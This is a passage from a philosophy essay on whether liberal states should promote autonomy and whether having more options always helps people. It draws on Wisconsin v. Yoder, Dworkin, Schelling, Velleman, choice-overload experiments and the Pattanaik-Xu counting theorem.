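Only *V*(*p*) changes from person to person. The other conditions describe states of affairs that the government treats as valuable in everyone's life, just as Anne treats playing the Cello Suites. Porter concludes that autonomy is a second-order value with first-order characteristics, and that anti-perfectionists should object to promoting such mixed values. He imagines a state that makes people go on early-morning runs, smiling, on the grounds that it is valuable "joyfully to follow the values of the Great Leader". Nobody who objected to these runs would stop objecting on learning that the value behind them was second-order.

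Porter's example is a little unfair, because Colburn's state would also forbid the runs. But Porter is right that the variable doesn't make autonomy neutral. He also mentions that a state could avoid much of the trouble by respecting autonomy without promoting it. A government that respects the farmer's autonomy doesn't force or trick him into leaving his farm. Only a government that promotes his autonomy has a reason to enlarge his option set, for example by sending him a careers adviser.

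Another critic, Rudisill (2012), argues in *Avoiding the Whiff of Paradox in the Liberal Promotion of Autonomy* that Colburn has not found a distinct third position between neutrality and perfectionism, and that his principle forbids either too much or too little. Colburn (2012) rejects both charges in *Autonomy-minded Anti-perfectionism*. Elsewhere he says that being a perfectionist only about autonomy is as close as one can get to complete anti-perfectionism. That may be true, but it implies that the position is not completely anti-perfectionist.

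### Choosing to obey

Philosophers call an account of autonomy *content-neutral* if it allows an autonomous person to choose anything, provided she chooses it in the right way. Gerald Dworkin defends such an account in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), and accepts that a person can autonomously decide to do whatever his mother or his priest tells him. On a *substantive* account, some choices are incompatible with autonomy however the person came to make them. Marina Oshana, for example, argues that a monk who has handed over control of his daily life to his superiors is not autonomous, even if he joined the monastery freely and is content there.

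A government that promoted Oshana's kind of autonomy would be taking sides against the novice, and could try to talk her out of her vows. Promoting the content-neutral kind seems much less likely to favour some ways of life over others. If the novice has thought about her vows and made up her own mind, she is autonomous, and the government has no reason to object to her choice.

One woman might decide for herself to become a nun, while another enters the convent because her village sends one girl from each family. Even if the two live in neighbouring cells, say the same prayers and are equally happy, a government that promotes content-neutral autonomy prefers the first woman's life because she chose it. Such a government is neutral about what people choose, including between an office and a convent, but it isn't neutral about how they come to have a way of life.

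In many cases this hardly matters. The farmer might decide after one conversation with a careers adviser that he wants to stay, and he has lost only an hour. It matters much more to people who believe that they should receive their way of life from their parents or from God, and that treating it as one option among several misunderstands it. For them, the adviser's visit is itself harmful, whatever anyone decides afterwards.

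The damage also depends on how far the government goes. It could make sure that everyone knows they may leave their community and can manage if they do. Or it could try to get as many people as possible to examine their lives as thoroughly as possible, and then it would want schools that unsettle children's beliefs. Both policies promote content-neutral autonomy, but only the first is one a traditional community could live with for long.

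### Quong's charge that the middle position is unstable

In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Quong argues that nobody can base politics on autonomy and then refuse to promote any other ideal. He calls the position *comprehensive antiperfectionism*, because it starts from an ideal of how to live, and he attributes versions of it to Ronald Dworkin, Mill and Kymlicka. Colburn (2012), in *In Defence of Comprehensive Liberalism*, sets out four arguments that Quong makes against it:

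1. Nobody has shown that autonomy is so important that it must always outweigh everything else.
2. Even if it is, this is a view of the good life, and just as controversial as its rivals.
3. A state that promotes autonomy and no other ideal is on the same footing as any perfectionist state, because every perfectionist wants to promote some ideals and not others.
4. Even if everyone accepted that autonomy comes first, the state could still promote other ideals in ways that don't damage autonomy, such as subsidies and advertising.

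Colburn considers the fourth argument the most powerful. He replies that an autonomous person must be responsible for how her life goes. Her life must go as it does because of her own free actions, and it must be appropriate to praise her, blame her or hold her to the consequences. Successful coercion always reduces this responsibility. So a state committed to autonomy may not coerce people for their own good, even to stop them from choosing something worthless.

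This is a good argument against coercion, but it's harder to see how responsibility could rule out a subsidy. If the state sells opera tickets at half price, the people who buy them still choose to go, and we'd hold them responsible for how they spent the evening. Taxpayers have less choice about paying, but the same is true of any tax, including one that pays for teaching people to be autonomous.

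In *Are liberal perfectionism and neutrality mutually exclusive?* (2015), Eldar Sarajlic rejects Quong's claims that the middle position is incoherent and that liberal perfectionists are bound to be paternalists. He argues that Quong reaches both conclusions only by making substantive assumptions about personal autonomy, and that perfectionism and neutrality may converge.

Sarajlic is right that much depends on what autonomy is, but this may not help the middle position very much. Few people will reject an undemanding account of autonomy, but subsidising the opera doesn't damage autonomy in that sense, so Quong's fourth argument succeeds. On a more demanding account, any official attempt to steer people's choices might damage their autonomy, and the state would have to give up such subsidies. Many more people will also reject that account, which strengthens Quong's second argument. A defender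 of the middle position needs an account demanding enough to answer the fourth argument but uncontroversial enough to answer the second.

### Autonomy as one contested ideal among others

Quong would rather not base politics on an ideal of the good life. In *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, an interview with Marshall, he says that liberal institutions should provide a fair framework within which people follow their own plans, and that people can endorse these institutions without holding a liberal view about how to live. This approach is called *political liberalism*, and its other best-known defenders are Charles Larmore and the later Rawls.

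Larmore argues in *Political Liberalism* (1990) that Kant and Mill were wrong to tie liberalism to autonomy and individuality. Romantic critics of the Enlightenment valued custom and belonging, and held that people cannot stand back from their deepest loyalties and choose them. Larmore thinks reasonable people can side with the Romantics, so a state that wants their support should rest on what both sides can share, which he takes to be equal respect and a willingness to look for common ground when people disagree.

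Martha Nussbaum adds that a state can wrong people without forcing them to do anything. In *Perfectionist Liberalism and Political Liberalism* (2011), she compares a state that endorses autonomy with one that establishes a church but leaves everyone free to worship elsewhere. Members of other faiths keep their liberties, but their government has told them that their beliefs are second-rate. She thinks Raz's state does this to citizens who believe obedience to God matters more than choosing for oneself.

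The novice could make the same complaint about a grant from Raz's state. A defender of Raz could reply that governments routinely contradict their citizens, such as when they fund research on evolution. But a government has to rely on science to set a research budget, whereas it doesn't have to declare that autonomy is part of a good life to let people leave convents.

Political liberals also have to leave some people out. Quong tries to justify state power only to people who already accept basic liberal values such as freedom and equality. On his view, the state owes no justification to someone who thinks it should punish apostasy. Political liberalism is therefore neutral only among people who already share these values.

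Some perfectionists would rather avoid the quarrel about autonomy. In *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism*, Mang includes the value of practical reason among the widely accepted judgements on which moderate perfectionists would let the state act. On this basis, a government could teach children to reason well without mentioning self-authorship. Mang reports an objection from Collis Tahzib, another perfectionist, that reasonable people arguably might reject any of these judgements. The objection seems stronger against the value of practical reason than against the value of friendship. Hardly anybody denies that friendship improves a life, but some religious parents think too much confidence in one's own reasoning is dangerous.

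### Wisconsin v. Yoder

Each of these positions has implications for how the state treats children. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court considered the case of three fathers from Amish communities who refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade. The children were 14 and 15 years old, and Wisconsin required attendance until 16. A local court convicted the fathers and fined them five dollars each.

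The fathers accepted reading, writing and arithmetic but objected to high school, which they thought taught competition and worldly success at the age when their children should be learning farm work and Amish habits from their families. An expert witness testified that compulsory high school could eventually destroy the Old Order Amish community.

The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that enforcing the law would violate their freedom of religion, and that one or two more years of formal schooling would do little for the state's interest in producing capable citizens. Wisconsin had argued that some children might leave the community and be unprepared. Burger thought this was speculative, since nobody had shown that Amish people who left became a burden on society.

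Burger's opinion protects an unpopular way of life, but it is not neutral between ways of life. He praised the Amish at some length for being hardworking and law-abiding. He also wrote that the fathers would have lost if their objection had been philosophical, like Henry David Thoreau's rejection of the society of his day. A secular family who wanted the same upbringing for the same number of years would have had to pay the fine.

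Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and left out the children's. One of the children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she shared her father's objection to high school, so Douglas agreed with the ruling in her father's case, but the other two had not testified. He pointed out that a child might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer", and that an Amish child whose schooling ends early may never get the chance.

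William Galston defends the ruling. In *Two Concepts of Liberalism* (1995) he distinguishes two kinds of liberalism. One grew out of the Enlightenment and prizes autonomy, and the other grew out of the Reformation and tries to let very different groups live together. He prefers the second, and writes that liberalism is about "the protection of diversity, not the valorization of choice". A state that promotes autonomy through its schools puts pressure on every group whose members live by tradition or faith, so it may reduce the variety of ways of life available even as it gives each individual more choice.

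Galston insists that people must be able to leave their group. For that, they must know that there are other ways to live, be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing, and be capable of taking part in at least one way of life outside the group. These conditions closely resemble those that Porter identified as part of autonomy. But Galston wants the state to guarantee only a minimum, and he thinks that beyond it the state has no reason to prefer people who examine their lives to people who don't.

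Rawls reaches a similar position in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He would require schools to teach children their constitutional rights and prepare them to support themselves, but not to cultivate autonomy as an ideal. Children would learn, for instance, that leaving their religion is not a crime. He admits that even this education may lead some children towards a liberal view of life, and thinks we may have to accept this with regret. His requirements are neutral in their justification and aim, but not in their effects.

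The philosopher Joel Feinberg sides with the children in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), arguing that adults must hold some of children's rights in trust for them. A young child can't yet choose a career or a religion, but her parents can violate her right to do so later by closing off the choice now. Education should therefore send her into adulthood with "as many open opportunities as possible". Feinberg presents this as the neutral policy, because the state would expose her to a wide variety of influences without favouring any of them, and leave the rest to her own talents and inclinations. He doubts, however, that the two years in dispute would make much difference to the careers open to an Amish child.

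Claudia Mills replied in a 2003 article that no upbringing can keep every future open. Suppose a child has 20 spare hours a week. Becoming a concert violinist takes 10 hours of practice a week from the age of eight, and growing up to be a competent Amish farmer takes 10 hours a week of working beside her father. She can keep both futures open, but then she has no time for gymnastics. If she instead does ten activities for two hours each, she will probably lose every future that needs an early start. Mills doubts that trying a little of everything is better for a child than deep involvement in something, and a faith is hard to know from the outside.

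High school would therefore have made careers such as oceanography easier for the Amish children to reach, but it might also have made it harder for them to become adults who are at home in an Amish community. It would have left them with *more* open futures only if we count each career separately and the Amish life as a single option. Someone who thinks the Amish life differs more from those careers than the careers differ from each other could instead count two options, the Amish life and the modern one, and Feinberg's principle would then give no clear answer.

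Mills's argument works against maximising a child's options, but much less well against guaranteeing her a minimum. It would not excuse parents who never taught their daughter to read, or who told her that the law forbade her to leave. An Amish child can learn to read, find out that she may leave and acquire skills that somebody outside would pay for, without giving up the hours she needs to learn her parents' way of life. Some parents will object even to this, because they think that a child who has never imagined leaving is better off. A state that overrules them is not neutral towards their view of a good life, although it can argue that the life in question belongs to the child, a reason that doesn't depend on the value of having many options.

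In Wisconsin v. Yoder, Justice Douglas proposed asking the children themselves whether they wanted to stay in school. This would have respected each child's wishes without counting the futures open to them, and it would have worked for Frieda Yoder, who knew what she wanted. But she was 15 and had grown up among people who all gave the same answer. A 15-year-old at the local high school would also have grown up among people who mostly agreed about whether to stay in school, yet nobody would have thought to call her to testify.

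## When an extra option makes a person worse off

Premise 2 of the argument for more options is that a person can leave an unwanted option unused without becoming worse off. Gerald Dworkin made the best-known case against this premise in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988, first published as an article in 1982).

Dworkin asks whether an extra choice can itself do harm, other things being equal. *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement* (Annegarn 2014) applies his argument to parents who might one day be able to alter their children's genes, and lists the cases he sets aside. A second piece of rotten meat does not improve a menu of steak, trout and rotten meat, but the diner can ignore it. More horses in a race make it harder to back the winner, but only because the chance of picking the right one falls.

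Some options, such as Wall's enticing options, harm people by tempting them, and people who make mistakes may do better with fewer options. But premise 2 faces a more serious problem if an option can harm someone who makes no mistakes.

### Deciding, and having to explain

Most simply, an extra option can make a person worse off because deciding takes effort. The novice has a month to answer the company's job offer, and if she takes it seriously she'll spend part of that month reading the contract and worrying. This usually isn't a strong objection to premise 2, because she can throw the letter away unread. The objection is stronger when so much is at stake that doing so would be reckless.

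People may also misjudge how much they would want to decide. The encyclopedia entry *Choice Behavior* reports that 65 per cent of healthy people say they would want to choose their own treatment if they got cancer, but only 12 per cent of people with cancer want to. This is a reason not to ask only healthy people whether patients need more options, though it doesn't prove that the choice harms patients, who may be too ill to want it.

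A person who has an option also becomes answerable for not using it. Dworkin writes that once he knows he has a choice, "my failure to choose now counts against me." His example is prenatal testing. Before doctors could test a fetus for Down's syndrome, nobody could ask the parents of a child with the condition why they had let it happen. Once a test exists and abortion is legal, people can ask, and the parents may have to answer for the rest of their lives.

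Stith (2011) describes the same thing happening with money. If people could legally sell a kidney, a poor woman who kept both of hers might ask a friend for a loan and be told that she could have sold one. She may have been wise to keep her kidneys, but her friend is less sympathetic because she had a choice. There is some evidence that people react this way. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Choice Do We Have?* describes research by the psychologist Krishna Savani in which thinking about choices made people less sympathetic to others and less willing to support policies that help them.

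The friend is at fault, not the option, but a government that expects friends to behave like this can't tell the woman that the new option leaves her no worse off.

An extra option may also bring pressure from other people to take it. Dworkin expected that easier ways of choosing a baby's sex would expose parents to pressure from relatives. In Annegarn's example, once a few athletes take steroids, the others can still refuse, but only by giving up goals they have trained towards for years.

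The farmer could face something similar. Suppose the law used to forbid families from selling farmland to outsiders, and the government repeals it. He doesn't want to sell, but his sister would like her share in cash. She had no reason to argue with him about it under the old law, but now she can ask him every Christmas why he won't sell.

Dworkin accepts that people may have a right to such options, or that the options may be worth having anyway, and he doesn't conclude that the law should forbid them. In either case, society has to put up with the pressure. That is reasonable, but it means weighing the pressure as a drawback against the benefits, and according to premise 2 there is no drawback.

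### A buyer who gains by losing an option

The economist Thomas Schelling found cases in which a person does better by destroying one of his own options. In bargaining, he writes, "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate" (*An Essay on Bargaining*, 1956).

His example is a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller the contract.

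Suppose the seller would accept any price above $15,000, and he names a final price of either $19,000 or $16,000. The buyer then pays or walks away. Each cell in the table gives the buyer's gain in dollars, followed by the seller's.

| Seller's final price | Buyer pays, no bet | Buyer pays after the bet | Buyer walks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19,000 | 1,000; 4,000 | −4,000; 4,000 | 0; 0 |
| $16,000 | 4,000; 1,000 | 4,000; 1,000 | 0; 0 |

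Without the bet, the seller asks for $19,000, because he knows that the buyer would rather gain $1,000 than nothing. After the bet, paying $19,000 would leave the buyer $4,000 worse off, so he would walk away. The seller can see this, so he asks for $16,000. The buyer gains an extra $3,000 by making it too expensive for himself to pay more.

The notation for option sets left this out because it held other people's behaviour fixed when a person's set grew. But the seller chooses his price based on what the buyer can pay. If the buyer regains the option of paying $19,000, the option of paying $16,000 disappears.

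Schelling thinks union leaders do something similar when they stir up their members before a wage negotiation. If they want $2 and expect the employer to offer $1.60, it helps if the members would throw them out for accepting less than $2. Dworkin's own example is the night cashier in a shop, who would rather not be able to open the safe. His reason is that every robber knows, as he does, that he would open it at gunpoint, and not that he fears opening it at the wrong moment.

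Binding oneself doesn't always work. The seller might commit to $19,000 first, or pay the third person to cancel the bet. If both men commit at the same time, there is no sale, and both are worse off. When it does work, the buyer's extra $3,000 comes from the seller, so a government that enforced such bets would help whoever was better placed to make them.

These cases refute premise 2 whatever a person's conception of the good. A convent buying a house can gain from the same trick as a property developer can. But the cases don't show that extra options do more harm to some ways of life than to others.

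### The harm of being asked

The philosopher David Velleman describes a harm from extra options that does affect some people more than others. In *Against the Right to Die*, he points out that a person who is invited to dinner can go or refuse, but can no longer be absent without having refused. She might prefer going to refusing and still wish that nobody had asked, because the invitation took away the situation she liked best.

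Asking her first whether she would like an invitation usually won't help, since that question is just as awkward. A host who wants to spare her has to decide for himself not to ask.

Velleman uses this reasoning to oppose a legal right to euthanasia. He assumes that patients never choose wrongly, so that nobody would die who was better off alive. His argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Most people regard being alive as a given. Once a patient has a formal option to die, others will regard him as choosing to live.
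2. People ask each other to justify their choices, so he may now feel that he has to justify being alive.
3. An ill person may depend on the company and respect of others for much of what still makes life worth living. If he can't justify himself to them, he risks losing it.
4. He has grounds to expect that he will fail, because our culture thinks little of passive and dependent lives, and because his relatives may bear the cost of caring for him.
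5. He may therefore be right to choose death, even though he would have been best off if nobody had offered it.

This can happen even if the relatives say nothing. Velleman compares the right to die with a right to duel in a society obsessed with honour. There, it may be sensible for a man to accept a challenge, because people will despise him if he refuses. If duels were impossible, no one could despise him for refusing one.

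Velleman insists that this isn't paternalism. A paternalist takes options away from people who might use them badly, whereas Velleman objects to the harm we do by making the offer. He still thinks doctors should help some patients to die, and he would permit but not require them to offer this help.

*An Institutional Right to Die Neither Coercive Nor Immoral* answers Velleman with the case of Maynard, a patient who decided at 29 to use such a law. Having the option restored her sense of control when fear and pain might otherwise have taken over. Velleman can accept this, since he agrees that some patients rightly welcome the option, though he doubts that any general rule could pick them out. He gives no figures on how many patients would suffer from having the option. We would need those figures to decide whether the law is a good one, but a single patient who suffers in the way he describes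 is enough to refute premise 2.

Maynard and Velleman's patient had the same option, but its effect on them depended on what they valued and who was around them. Maynard wanted control over how her life ended. Someone who regards her life as a gift that is not hers to dispose of may find it painful even to be asked whether she wants to end it.

The farmer has a milder version of this problem. Once he has turned down the job in the city, his children will grow up knowing that he could have left.

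### A vow she can take back

Dworkin's last kind of disadvantage concerns commitments. In a country without divorce, a couple who marry know that they will stay married, and this affects what they expect of each other and how much they put up with. If the country legalises divorce, they can still marry and stay together for life. But even if they never want to divorce, they can no longer enter a marriage that neither can leave.

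A vow of lifelong obedience works the same way. Suppose the novice wants to vow to stay until she dies, and a new law allows every nun to cancel her vows whenever she likes. The law gives her the option to cancel, but she can no longer make the vow she wanted to make. If she says the same words, she now promises only to obey until she changes her mind, which is hardly more than saying that she feels like obeying at the moment.

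The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit treats irrevocability as a defining feature of the great turning points in people's lives. She notes that people can more or less undo much of what they do by apologising or paying compensation. The novice is looking for something she can't undo in this way.

She may also find a permanent vow easier to keep. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) observes that more people quit smoking than manage to limit themselves to a few cigarettes a day, because after the first exception there is no obvious place to stop. A nun who is free to leave might ask herself on every bad day whether to go. The permanence of the vow also matters to the other nuns, because if any of them can leave, a woman who has given the order everything she owns has less reason to trust that it will still exist when she is old.

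Defenders of more options have a good reply, which is that the power to bind oneself is itself a very valuable option. Losing the permanent vow harmed the novice, so the government should let her choose between a permanent vow and one she can cancel. She would have her own vow back, and nobody who wants the revocable vow would lose anything. The reply also works for Schelling's buyer, who needs courts that will enforce his bet.

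Some American states do something like this by offering couples a *covenant marriage*, which is harder to leave than an ordinary one. Ramseyer discusses a similar proposal by Rasmusen and Stake. He thinks it would lower the divorce rate mainly by making marriages better rather than by trapping people in bad ones, since couples who expect to stay together get more out of what they put into the marriage.

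The reply works in many cases, but somebody has to enforce the commitment, and the law is often unwilling. A review in Partisan Review (1984) reports Schelling's point that a man who overeats cannot have himself locked up on a "fat farm" if he later objects. A nun can make her vow nearly permanent by giving away her money and never learning another trade, but she can't get a court to enforce it, and few people would want the police to bring her back if she left at fifty.

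Some commitments also depend on everyone else making them. Dworkin gives the example of a law against working on the Sabbath. If the government repeals it, a shopkeeper can still close his shop, and even sign a contract that forces him to. But he also wanted to be sure that everyone else would rest, and he can't sign a contract for the whole town. Likewise, if the farmer binds himself to his land for life, his neighbours can still leave the valley.

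The option of binding oneself can also create the problems it was meant to prevent. If a couple can choose a covenant marriage, the partner who would prefer the ordinary kind has to explain why. When ordinary marriage was the only kind, nobody could infer anything from a partner's choosing it. A couple who were happy with the old arrangement may now quarrel about which kind to choose.

So the reply shows that a government should consider commitments when deciding which options to offer, and should often protect ways of making them. But it can't show that adding an option is always harmless, because the power to bind oneself can do harm like any other option.

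### Jam, chocolates and shrinking doors

Experiments are needed to find out how often extra options harm people. In the most famous one, published in 2000 as *When Choice Is Demotivating*, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a Californian supermarket and alternated between 24 kinds of jam and 6. Of the 242 shoppers who passed the large display, 145 stopped, and 4 of those (about 3 per cent) bought a jar. Of the 260 who passed the small one, 104 stopped, and 31 of those (about 30 per cent) bought a jar.

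(In the version that *The paradox of choice* repeats from a popular book, the supermarket showed 24 flavours on one day and 6 on the next, and sold ten times as much on the second day. The real figures are impressive enough, at nearly eight times as many jars.)

In another of their experiments, students who picked a chocolate from 6 enjoyed it more than students who picked from 30. But students who had to eat a chocolate that the experimenter picked were much less satisfied than those who picked their own, as Forbes' *I'm Pro-Choice* (2005) points out. So even the work that made choice overload famous doesn't suggest that people are better off without a choice.

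Other researchers have struggled to find the effect. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010), Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with a total of 5,036 participants. The average standardised difference was 0.02, which is practically nothing on a scale where 0.2 counts as small. Some experiments found harm from more options and others found benefits, and the researchers could not identify conditions that reliably produced overload.

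Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman tried again in 2015 with 99 results from 7,202 participants. They argued that the average of zero hides a pattern, because more options tend to do harm under certain conditions:

- The decision is difficult, for instance because time is short.
- The options are hard to compare, and none is clearly best.
- People don't know what they want.
- They have to make a choice, and can't just look around.

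This is the more useful result, though it comes from sorting earlier experiments after the fact, which makes it easier to find patterns that later experiments won't confirm. It fits the three lives fairly well. The novice and the farmer know what they want, so they could probably ignore 24 jams or 24 jobs without much trouble. Although the graduate is the one who wants a long list, she has weaker preferences between careers and is more likely to find it exhausting.

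Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely tested whether people cling to options that aren't worth keeping. In *Keeping Doors Open* (2004), students played a computer game with three doors and 100 clicks. One click opened a door, and each further click inside the room earned a little money. The best plan was to try each room briefly and then stay in one. In some games, a neglected door would shrink and finally vanish unless the player spent a click on it. Players in these games kept going back to save their doors, and earned about 15 per cent less as a result. Many did so even when each switch cost them money.

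The doors themselves did no harm, since a player who let them vanish would have lost nothing. The game shows that people will pay for options they don't need, so how much people want an option is a poor guide to how much good it does them. This may not hold for careers, because the rooms in the game paid about the same throughout, whereas a trade that looks useless today may be a person's only income in ten years.

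Large surveys also make it hard to believe that too much choice is the usual problem. In 2022, Elena Reutskaja, Nathan Cheek, Iyengar and the psychologist Barry Schwartz published a survey of 7,436 people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. Outside the United States, people complained of too little choice more often than too much, and those with too little tended to be less satisfied. The result is more convincing because Iyengar and Schwartz had done much to popularise the idea of choice overload.

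So the jam result does not hold as a general law, but there is reasonable support for the weaker claim that having many options sometimes does harm. Most of this research is about shopping, so it provides little evidence about vows. It has almost no bearing on Velleman's argument, because nobody asks shoppers to justify buying nothing.

### Children whose mothers chose

Iyengar and Lepper had already found that the value of choosing for oneself varies between cultures. In *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999), they gave word puzzles to 105 Anglo-American and Asian-American children aged seven to nine in San Francisco. Some children chose which puzzles to do, some were told that the experimenter had chosen for them, and some were told that their mothers had.

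The Anglo-American children did best when they chose for themselves, solving about two and a half times as many puzzles as when they thought their mothers had chosen. The Asian-American children solved the most when they thought their mothers had chosen, about 30 per cent more than when they chose for themselves, and the fewest when the experimenter, a stranger, chose for them.

This was one fairly small study of children in one city. In *Who Makes the Choice?* (2008), Xue-hua Bao and Shui-fong Lam examined the same question among children in Hong Kong and found that choosing for themselves mattered less to children who felt close to the adult who chose for them. That supports part of the original finding, but suggests that closeness may explain more of it than culture does.

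People also differ over which actions they see as choices. In *What Counts as a Choice?* (2010), Savani and four colleagues reported five studies comparing Americans and Indians. Americans were more likely than Indians to describe the same everyday actions as choices, whether their own or somebody else's. Indians were more likely to see an action as a choice when it was a response to another person than when it was not.

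An extra option can burden a person by making others expect them to justify turning it down, but this burden can be hard to predict. If a person's neighbours don't think of staying on the family farm as a choice, they may not demand an explanation when that person turns down a job in the city. The same offer could therefore be a burden in one village but not in another, and counting options wouldn't reveal the difference.

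Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's *self-determination theory* seems to contradict all this. According to the theory, everyone needs autonomy, whatever their culture. In 2003, Valery Chirkov, Ryan and two colleagues tested this claim by asking 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed various customs. In all four countries, people who followed customs because they agreed with them reported greater well-being than people who did so under pressure or to avoid guilt.

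This is a correlation, and happier people may find it easier to agree with the customs around them. But it doesn't conflict with the puzzle experiment, because the theory's supporters use "autonomy" to mean *willingness*, not the number of options a government might count. A person acts willingly when she endorses what she is doing. A child who trusts her mother can willingly do the puzzle her mother picked. On this theory, a graduate with forty job offers isn't acting autonomously if she takes one because her parents would otherwise be ashamed of her.

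Under self-determination theory, the novice therefore has the autonomy she needs if she prays and obeys because she believes in that life, even though her day contains almost no decisions. A government that wanted to promote this kind of autonomy would have a strong reason to make sure that nobody had forced her into the convent. It would also have to ask her whether she endorsed her life there, which it couldn't learn by sending her a second job offer.

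## How options are counted, and what the count assumes

Premise 3 is that options can be measured without relying on a conception of the good. The obvious method is to count them. Hardly anyone would defend counting as a serious measure of freedom, but two economists proved that anyone who accepts three harmless-looking rules must measure freedom this way.

### A theorem that forces counting

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) ask how to rank option sets by the freedom of choice they offer. Let *A* ≽ *B* mean that set *A* offers at least as much freedom as set *B*, let *A* ≻ *B* mean that it offers more, and let *A* ∼ *B* mean that the two offer the same. The three axioms are:

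1. **Indifference between no-choice situations.** {*x*} ∼ {*y*} for any options *x* and *y*. A person with only one option has the same freedom of choice whatever that option is.
2. **Monotonicity.** {*x*, *y*} ≻ {*x*} whenever *x* and *y* are different. Two options offer more freedom than one.
3. **Independence.** If *x* is in neither *A* nor *B*, then *A* ≽ *B* exactly when *A* ∪ {*x*} ≽ *B* ∪ {*x*}. Adding the same new option to both sets doesn't change which offers more freedom.

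If a ranking is consistent and satisfies all three, then *A* ≽ *B* exactly when *A* has at least as many members as *B*.

The proof starts from axiom 1, which gives {red car} ∼ {train}. By axiom 3, adding a blue car to both sides gives {blue car, red car} ∼ {blue car, train}. In the same way, we can swap any option in a set for one outside it without changing how much freedom the set offers, so two sets of the same size always tie. For sets of different sizes, we start from axiom 2 and add further options to both sides one at a time, which keeps the larger set ahead.

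The car example also shows what is wrong with the result. Pattanaik and Xu themselves remark that a blue car and a train seem to offer more freedom of choice than a blue car and a red car, and they call the counting rule "naive". Axiom 3 causes the problem. A blue car gives someone who has only a train a new way to travel, but it gives someone who already has a red car little more than a choice of colour.

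Counting looks neutral because of Axiom 1, which ranks any two people with one option each equally, so nobody has to judge either life to apply it. If two women long to enter the same convent, but one can only do that and the other can only sell insurance, the axiom ranks them equally. The second woman may well question the purpose of a ranking that ignores whether she can live the life she wants.

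### One option or fifty

To count options, we first have to decide where one option stops and the next begins. Philosophers call this the problem of *individuation*. The company's offer to the farmer is one option if we describe it as taking the job, but fifty if he can choose among fifty desks and we count each choice separately.

Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, imagines a state that permits only heterosexual marriage but issues marriage licences in many slightly different fonts and layouts. If there are fifty designs and each counts separately, this state offers fifty kinds of marriage. A state that also lets same-sex couples marry, but prints only one licence, offers two kinds. To rank the second state higher, as we should, we have to say that it matters whom people may marry and that the licence's design doesn't.

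Describing options more broadly doesn't avoid the judgement. If "practising a religion" is a single option, a government can close every place of worship except one without changing the count. Pattanaik and Xu's theorem doesn't help, because it takes the list of distinct options as given.

### Whose preferences should count

Amartya Sen thinks it "absurd to dissociate the extent of our freedom from our preferences". On this view, a person choosing between three jobs she would hate has less freedom than a person choosing between three she would love. If we weight options by the preferences of the person who has them, the fifty desks no longer count, while the novice's convent counts for a great deal. Officials also don't have to judge whether a convent is worth wanting, because they rely on the novice's own judgment.

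Measuring freedom by people's preferences is a problem because preferences adapt to what people can get. Suppose a government closes the only road out of the farmer's valley. Ten years later most people there have stopped wanting to leave, and the measure would show that they have recovered much of their freedom. Such a measure may also ignore freedom of choice altogether. If an option set is worth only as much as the best thing in it, the government could remove everything except each person's favourite and nobody would have lost anything. Sen doesn't value option sets this way, so he needs some other reason to count the options the farmer doesn't prefer.

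In *Evaluating choice*, Jones and Sugden (1982) instead say that an extra option adds to a person's choice if someone with reasonable preferences might pick it. A plate of rotten meat therefore adds nothing, but the road out of the valley still counts after everybody has stopped using it, because a reasonable person might want to leave.

Someone then has to decide which preferences are reasonable. An official who can't imagine a reasonable person entering an enclosed order for life will record no loss when the last convent closes. If he admits the novice's preferences, he also has to decide whether those of Raz's pebble-counter are reasonable. If he admits every possible preference, every option is somebody's favourite, and he is again just counting options.

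The economist Robert Sugden, who proposed this approach with Jones, later decided that no measure of opportunity could do what liberals want. On Garnett's account, he argued in 2003 that all such measures are "biased against individuality and originality", because they rest on assumptions about what people might normally or reasonably choose. They therefore give no weight to what a person needs if she wants to live in a way nobody has thought of.

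### Weights for diversity

Another repair deals directly with the two cars. *A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe, 2002), which was partly motivated by biodiversity, lists the attributes that matter, gives each a weight, and adds up the weights of all the attributes that at least one member of the set has. An attribute counts only once, however many members share it. Adding a red car to a set with a blue one therefore adds little, because the blue one already has the attribute of being a car.

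How much variety a set of options is counted as having depends on how the differences between them are weighted. Suppose one town has a Carmelite convent and a Benedictine convent, and another has a Carmelite convent and an insurance office. Most outsiders would say that the second town offers more variety. But to a woman entering religious life, the two orders pray and live by such different rules that choosing between them is the most important decision of her life, while one office is much like another.

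| | Outsider's weights | Novice's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Life in a convent | 5 | 5 |
| Work in an office | 5 | 1 |
| Carmelite rule | 1 | 5 |
| Benedictine rule | 1 | 5 |
| **Total for the two convents** | **7** | **15** |
| **Total for the Carmelite convent and the office** | **11** | **11** |

Counting is a special case of this method. If each option's only attribute is being that particular option, and every such attribute has a weight of 1, the total is the number of options. So a person who counts options is still choosing weights, because she gives every option the same one.

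Garnett accepts that judgements about variety depend on values. He discusses the philosopher Lawrence Crocker's claim that someone who can be a pitcher or a poet is freer than someone who can be a pitcher or a shortstop (two positions in baseball). We agree because we sort jobs by what people do in them. If we sorted them by first letter, the pitcher and the poet would be in the same group.

But he thinks these values are usually broad ones that most people share. Two people can agree that a choice between two packets of contraceptives is narrower than a choice between contraception and abortion, even if they disagree about which choice is more valuable. This reply works well for cars and trains, but less well for the convents, because people who disagree about how to live often also disagree about which differences are important.

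### Two possible future tastes

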